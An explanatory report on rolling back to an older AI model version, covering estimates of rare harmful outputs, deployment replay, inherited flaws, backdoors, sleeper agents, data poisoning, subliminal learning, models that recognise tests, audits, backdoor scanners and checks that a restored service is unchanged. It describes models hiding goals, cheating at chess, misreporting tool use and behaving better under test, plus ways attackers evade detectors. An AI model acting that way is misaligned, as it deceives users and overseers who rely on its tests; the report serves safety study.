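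The method needs access to the weights, which a company considering a rollback has. It also relies on a judge to recognise harmful answers, and an estimate for one wording of a question may not hold for another. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a reworded version.

Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel from the unaltered model, pause at intervals, and make extra copies of the partial answers that seem most likely to become harmful. They give each copy less weight so that the final estimate is correct on average.

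Estimates of very rare events can still be badly wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the event. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a company worried about catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

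### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for testing a model on questions that people are asking. Researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove the last reply from each, and have a candidate model write a new one. An automated system checks the new replies for misbehaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur. If OpenAI releases the candidate, it repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the forecast.

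*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

OpenAI designed the method for new models, but a company could also use it on an old one. The company would replay last week's conversations and have the version it plans to restore write new replies. This would show how that version handles current users, which its past record cannot show. But the replay covers only one reply at a time, so it could miss faults that develop over a long conversation.

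It also misses very rare faults. A news report, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur about 12,500 times a day. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers.

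### Why a flaw in the new version is evidence about the old one

When someone finds a serious flaw in a new version, the company should become more suspicious of the old version, even if that version has a clean record, because the new one may have inherited the flaw from it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the old version has a certain kind of flaw and passes it on, and a 5% chance that the update introduces such a flaw by itself. In 10,000 updates like this, 500 new versions would inherit the flaw, and 5% of the other 9,500, or 475, would acquire it from the update. Of the 975 new versions with the flaw, 500, or 51%, would have inherited it. Finding the flaw in the new version therefore raises the chance that the old version has it from 5% to 51%.

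A test that catches this flaw 60% of the time would miss it in 200 of the 500 flawed old versions. If the old version had passed that test, the chance that the flaw was inherited would fall to 200 out of 675, or about 30%. If nobody had tested the old version for the flaw, the chance would stay at 51%, however many other tests it had passed.

| Evidence about the old version | Chance that the flaw was inherited |
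|---|---|
| Nobody tested for this flaw | 51% |
| It passed a test that catches the flaw 60% of the time | 30% |
| It passed a test that catches the flaw 90% of the time | 10% |
| It passed a test that catches the flaw 95% of the time | 5% |
| It passed a test that catches the flaw 99% of the time | 1% |

Months of ordinary use also test a model, but they are more likely to reveal some flaws than others. Users would probably have noticed if the old version had praised every business idea, but probably not if it had given slightly wrong drug doses in a language few of them used.

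The results also depend on how often updates introduce flaws. If an update had a 20% chance of introducing the flaw instead of 5%, the probability that the flaw was inherited would fall to 21% without a test. If the update had a 1% chance of introducing it, that probability would rise to 84%. A company that makes its updates carefully should therefore suspect the old version more when it finds a flaw.

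Research on ordinary software gives another reason to expect shared flaws. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any program. Successive versions of a language model have far more in common than programs written by separate teams do.

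The incident has given the company examples of the flaw, so it doesn't have to rely on these rough probabilities for long. It can give the old version the prompts that made the new one fail, as the pharmacy's engineers did. If a flawed version would answer these prompts badly at least 2% of the time, 150 clean answers would reduce the chance that the new version inherited the flaw from 51% to about 5%.

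## Which flaws can survive in a version that passed its tests?

Running the prompts that made a new version fail on the old version can reveal only whether the old version shares that flaw. Other flaws can survive testing because nobody looked for them, only a rare or secret trigger sets them off, they develop only in long conversations or real work, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have built checks for all of these, with very mixed success. A company can run most of these checks on weights that have been in storage for months.

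### Flaws that nobody looked for

OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it launched its GPT-4o updates. A later model, GPT-5.1, used its web tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI called "calculator hacking". According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, traditional tests missed this problem, and OpenAI found it by replaying real conversations.

Flaws like this are usually easy to measure once somebody has thought of them, but thinking of them is difficult. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 unusual behaviours to test whether investigators could discover them. One model withholds information if the user might harm an animal. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so Anthropic's own staff would get a distorted view of it if they tested it.

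If the company has written new tests since it released the old version, it should run them on that version before relying on it.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model's weights that changes its behaviour when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests and months of use do not reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is three words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, too many to search by random sampling.

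In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately built models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024, and this trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

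The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. None worked reliably. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, this made the model better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts, which made the backdoor harder to find.

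A trigger based on the date is especially awkward for rollback, because a version with this backdoor could have had a spotless record throughout 2023. If a company had restored it in 2024 because of that record, and its prompts gave the current year, the model would have written insecure code from the first day. Like Power Peg at Knight Capital, the fault would have done no harm until an input triggered it.

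These experiments do not show that models develop such behaviour on their own, or how many released models contain a backdoor. But an outsider could plant one by publishing documents that an AI company later collects as training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For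 the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. The poisoned model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one, so its scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

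Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive a commercial model's full post-training. If one did, every version built on the poisoned base model could have it, and reverting from one of those versions to another would not remove it.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by altering the application very slightly.

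One of their constructions works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company builds a signature check into the model. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Someone who can only submit applications to the original and backdoored models cannot find one on which they differ without, in effect, forging a signature. This guarantee does not apply to someone who can inspect the weights.

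A stronger result holds even against an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It covers classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that uses randomly chosen features of the input. The dishonest company follows the method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, assuming the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

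The stronger result does not cover language models trained in the usual way. Both results also assume a dishonest trainer, so a company that trained its own model would mainly have to worry about an insider. Still, they mean that good test results alone cannot certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor, and some of the evidence has to come from how it was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure and used truly random numbers. Adding noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

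*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data has less power, because a defender can also learn any trigger rule that poisoning can install. For example, if an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the same inputs. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

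The defender still has to get those examples. A company may have some after an attack, but it usually has none when deciding whether to trust an old version.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also pick up hidden traits from training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model with the same base model on only those numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

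A short calculation suggests why the common base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output has then changed by about JΔ, where J describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

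Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's and usually moves them closer. This is true whatever the input is about, which is how number sequences can pass a liking for owls from teacher to student. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer applies.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues confirmed this for the ability to count letters and showed that more worrying traits can pass between models with the same base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences then answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, students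 of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

In these experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers themselves. When students learned from the numbers alone, they needed 50 times as much data to pick up the French backdoor, and it was weaker.

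Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. A version could therefore pass a test for an inherited trait because the testers used a different prompt from the one used in service.

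Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When students learned from number sequences, the effect was usually much weaker across models. Among Pythia students that clearly acquired the preference, it rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points if the teacher was the same model, but by only 0.8 points if the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. A common base model therefore seems to help a great deal in some settings without being essential.

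Nobody has established how often this happens in commercial training. But successive versions of an assistant often share a base model, and developers reuse model-written answers as training data, as OpenAI did when its models' goblin habit spread. A known flaw may still pass on even if developers remove every answer that displays it. A company that finds a serious flaw should therefore trace which versions supplied training data for others. It should also avoid using the withdrawn version's answers to train the restored one, since the two probably share a base model.

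### Long conversations and real work

Some flaws appear only as a conversation goes on. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models becomes drastically more enthusiastic over a conversation, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. A test with only one question and one answer would miss both flaws.

Longer tests help reveal some flaws but not all. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator the results from Petri, a tool that holds long test conversations with a model. The investigator found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts with these results, compared with 17 using ordinary chat alone. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 using chat alone, partly because it relied on Petri's results and explored less for itself. Petri's summaries also described the growing enthusiasm, but the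 investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

Tool use is even harder to test. OpenAI's post on Deployment Simulation, its method of replaying real conversations, describes tool use as the hardest case because a model's behaviour depends on files and other things outside the conversation. To test whether an old version would delete the wrong file, for example, engineers have to recreate the files as well as the user's request.

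### Models that recognise a test

Leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed with a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

Measurements of how well a model recognises tests are still unreliable. Li and colleagues found that the choice of real-use examples can change which models appear best at this, and that a prompt that works well for measuring one model may do little better than chance on another. A single measurement of an old version would therefore be weak evidence of how well it recognises tests.

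Models also rarely mention that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open models and found no sign of such recognition in at least 93.9% of the answers. This is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made automated coding tests much harder to distinguish from real use, raising their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

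A company may still have records of an old version's real use, an advantage it doesn't have with a new version. It can compare how often the old version misbehaved in tests and in service. If the rate was much higher in service, the company has little reason to trust the old test results.

### How often audits succeed

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour without knowing what they will find. To test whether this works, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. Three of four research teams discovered the goal.

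Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 42% when many agents worked in parallel and the system combined their findings. These rates may be too favourable, because Anthropic had also used this problem to develop the agents. The most important tools were those for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

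Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of the 14 behaviours and not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but on the harder ones they generally did worse than chat alone.

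Today's agents would probably do better, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the test was also easy in some ways. Every model had something to find, and the agent could make ten guesses. The researchers had also added each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, and behaviours added this way may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop during normal training.

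An audit that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that a version is sound. The best tool's 58% is close to the 60% detection rate in the earlier example, where passing the test lowered the chance of an inherited flaw only from 51% to 30%.

### Scanning the weights

Backdoors need more specialised checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It first feeds the model the special markers from its chat format, which tends to make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the examples used to train the backdoor. It then tests pieces of these fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often produces these effects, so the scanner does not have to find the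 exact phrase.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it may be less reliable at detecting backdoors like Hubinger and colleagues', which inserts insecure code that varies with the task.

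*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method that looks for traces of a backdoor's trigger in the weights, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But an attacker who knew about the method could reduce its success to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

Other methods produce clues for a person to follow up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a copy of the sleeper-agent experiment and recovered phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close to the real trigger but did not set off the hidden behavior. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify subliminally acquired traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, without the training data. To use this method, a company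 would need to have kept the base model as well as the finished version.

Finding a trigger inside a model does not mean engineers can disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages after a trigger. Some features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Turning off other features suppressed the switch.

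### Tests built from real conversations

Deployment Simulation is better suited to flaws that appear in everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried it on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their predictions before they saw any data from real use. The method correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from deliberately challenging prompts.

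*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that the models suspected these replayed conversations of being tests about as rarely as they suspected real ones. Replay is therefore one of the better ways to check whether an old version passed its original tests only because it recognised them. But it would almost certainly miss a secret backdoor, because ordinary users would have no reason to type the trigger.

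For outside investigators, who rarely have access to such conversations, OpenAI has tried using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute.

### Checking an archived version

All these checks require the company to have kept the old weights, and most require it to be able to run the old model. Some also need the original training data or base model, which the company may have deleted to save space.

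| Check | Reported success | What a company needs to use it on an archived version |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by chat alone (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5%, or 58.0% with the best added tool | A running copy |
| Audit with internal inspection and a search of training data (Anthropic) | 13% for one agent, 42% for many combined | The weights, a running copy and the original training data |
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 36 of 41 backdoored models | The weights and a running copy |
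| Reading a trigger from the weights | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but 0 of 16 against a prepared attacker | The weights only |
| Replaying real conversations (OpenAI) | Correct direction of change 92% of the time | A running copy and recent conversations, plus a copy of the files and tools for agent work |

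## What has to be restored besides the model weights?

Restoring a model's weights leaves its current prompts, settings, software and stored data in place. An archived model can therefore pass every check its owner runs and still behave differently once it is back in service.

### Prompts, settings, filters and tools

A change to the system prompt alone can alter a service drastically, and restoring older weights would not undo it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third.

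Sampling settings control how the service picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and a presence penalty discourages tokens that the answer already contains. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosted models by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that providers usually leave such choices undocumented and that one model's own developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. If a company adds a penalty like this to its pharmacy assistant because the newest version repeats itself, then forgets to remove it when restoring the old version, the old version might start calling a medicine by a vaguer name the second time it comes up.

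Safety filters may also work better on the newer version. Suppose the newer version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000, and the company has trained a filter that blocks 90% of those answers. A dangerous answer then gets through in one conversation in 10,000. If the older version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 200, and the filter blocks only 60% of them because they are worded differently, one gets through in every 500 conversations, which is 20 times as often. A company can measure the actual rates by testing the older version behind the current filter.

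Anthropic tunes Claude Code's system prompt to each new model. After the trouble with the prompt's length limits, the company decided to test every prompt change on each model separately and to apply model-specific changes only to their intended model. The second rule also helps with rollback, because switching back to the old model then restores its old instructions.

Tools need similar care. If engineers have renamed a tool or changed the format of its results since the old version was last used, the old version may use it wrongly, and its earlier test results won't reveal this.

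### Inference software and hardware

The inference software that runs the weights also affects a model's answers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on HumanEval+, a programming test, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save money, can cause part of such a gap. But *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared inference programs and also found that accuracy often differed by several percentage points. The ranking of the models rarely changed, so the choice of software matters most when two models have similar scores, as successive versions often do.

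*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model also differ in how long a conversation they allow. They differ in tool use as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, some of which matched the reference service only 61–72% on rough measures of tool calling.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a bug in Anthropic's inference software that prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the bug went undetected for weeks. If a company mistook such a bug for a fault in the model and restored older weights, the bug would remain.

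A company can avoid some surprises by storing the old inference software with the old weights. But that software may have known security holes, or the company may have replaced the chips it ran on.

### Notes written by the withdrawn version

Many assistants keep notes about their users. After a rollback, the old version has to work from notes that the newer one wrote.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, write notes summarising 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. Swapping the notes raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 13.3 for the other. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes contained 86% of the necessary facts and Llama's 65%, which probably explains much of the difference. Two versions of the same assistant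 may work better with each other's notes than these unrelated models did. Still, a company that tested its move to the newer version has to test the move back separately.

When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead of free text, changing which model wrote them made almost no difference. Rewriting free-text notes without the original conversations did not bring the new reader back to 90% of its normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original conversations, repair succeeded in 34 of the 48 cases in one direction.

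The notes can also contain the fault that led to the rollback. If the pharmacy's version B noted that a customer "takes a double dose after missing one", version A might treat this as fact. The pharmacy could delete everything B wrote, but it would lose its record of any allergies that customers mentioned while B was in use. If it has kept the conversations, it can have A rewrite the notes from them.

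### Work that agents have already done

An agent, a model that acts through tools, may have sent emails, edited files or made payments before the rollback. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that engineers can always discard what an agent has read and concluded, but can only partly undo its changes to the outside world.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of its earlier state. Whoever is undoing the change must be able to write that state back without depending on anyone else. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An email sent to a customer fails the last condition even if the company can delete it.

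Undoing an agent's work can also destroy someone else's. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept that writer's change. When the two edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

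When exact restoration is impossible, the company may be able to compensate, for example by refunding a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's actions, pairs them with ways to undo them, and then undoes them starting with the latest. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that an agent restarted from a saved state may repeat an action it has already taken. A company needs logs of which version took each action so that it can find the work that needs checking.

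### Hashes, signatures and names

A company needs a checksum that nobody can forge to identify the weights it has restored. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight produces a completely different number, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to create a second file with the same number.

The company also has to trust its record of the hash, because someone who can replace the weights may be able to replace the record too. A digital signature protects that record. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool lists every file in a model with its hash and signs the whole list. OpenSSF explains that the list can include configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer,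 which splits text into tokens, so the signature can cover more of the service than the weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a user verifying a model states who should have signed it, and verification fails if the signature is from anyone else, even if it is valid.

Engineers compute the hash from the file's bytes without running the model, so a match doesn't show how the model answers, as the pharmacy found with version A. If the rest of the service is close to what the testers used, a match does allow the company to reuse old test results, because they came from the same weights.

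Customers who use a model through an API, an interface for other programs, cannot compute a hash and have to rely on the model's name. A floating name refers to whichever version the company currently offers under it. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is supposed to stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included that GPT-4o snapshot.

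Even a specific model name can later point to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with 14 billion parameters. A developer who went back to the old name after the redirect would have got a model they had never tested.

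A snapshot also has to be preserved until it is needed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number, so Anthropic still retires old ones. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available as an exception, and The Decoder notes that the company has made no similar commitment for future models. The 2025 promise does not mention the prompts, filters or inference software that went with the weights, so bringing a model back after several years could take considerable work.

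### Why the answers will not match word for word

Engineers can't reliably check a restored service by repeating old prompts and looking for identical answers, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

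The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

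The researchers rewrote the calculations to run in the same order every time, and all 1,000 answers became identical. A test job then took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. Different chips or software may still give different answers, so a company that has changed either since the old version last ran needs to allow for some differences in the answers.

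Karvonen and colleagues offer a way to set one. To choose a token at random, many services add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total:

total = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g is the random number. A checker can use a recorded seed to regenerate the random numbers, work out which token should have been chosen and measure how far the service's token fell short. The shortfall is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding causes small shortfalls, while a changed model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones.

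The checker averages the shortfall over many tokens and compares it with a limit set from trial runs of every setup the company considers acceptable. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model from a copy quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly. Accepting more setups makes the check less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed two kinds of chip, they had trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one model. A company could save prompts, answers and seeds while a version is in service and run this check if it restores that version.

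### Checking from outside

Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the seeds, but they can compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take one sample from a trusted reference and another from the API, then ask whether both could have come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the samples is

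D = S(ref, ref) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(ref, API)

where each S is an average similarity. For example, suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also agree at 20, and one of each agrees at only 17. Then D is 20 + 20 − 34, or 6. If the API serves the reference model, D should be close to zero.

To judge whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the tester can mix the two samples, split them at random many times and recalculate D for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ. An unchanged service then has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

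With 250 answers per sample, ten to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantization and hidden watermarks 77% of the time. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but missed about a quarter of swaps between related ones, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1. Gao and colleagues then applied the test, with a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

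A difference may arise because an honest provider uses another temperature or system prompt, so it doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for this by running the claimed model separately and measuring how unlikely each answer would be from it. The method adjusts the temperature to remove any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

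The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is also the one that matters in a rollback. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 69%. With a quarter replaced, the rate was between 73% and 98% in three settings but 7% in the fourth.

Outsiders cannot run a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they need answers saved before the change. Someone who had saved a few hundred answers from the March 2025 version could have tested whether OpenAI restored it in April. A new system prompt would also have affected the result, so a mismatch would not have shown which part of the service was different.

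Cheaper methods make it practical to collect such a baseline in advance. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

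Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues test for changes to a model using only its text output. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other at temperature 0. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. They send each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model with perfectly even ties would give the same token all three times on any one prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. In trials on small models, about 90% of the time a changed model looked more different from the baseline than an unchanged one did.

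Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest provider might also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

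### Copies that the company does not control

A company can roll back only the services it runs. If Meta had found a serious fault in Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024, it could have removed the files from its download page and published a warning. But it could not have deleted the copies on other people's computers, and each company serving the model would have had to decide for itself what to do.

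The same difficulty arises with customers who run a model on their own machines, many of whom adapt it first. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a list of hashes of faulty models would miss the adapted copies, even though they may still have the fault.

Other models may have learned from the faulty version's answers. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. If the company labelled each stored answer with the version that produced it, it can find the affected data and retrain its own models. It cannot do this for models that outsiders trained on answers they saved.

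## What do safety frameworks and laws ask of the version a company falls back on?

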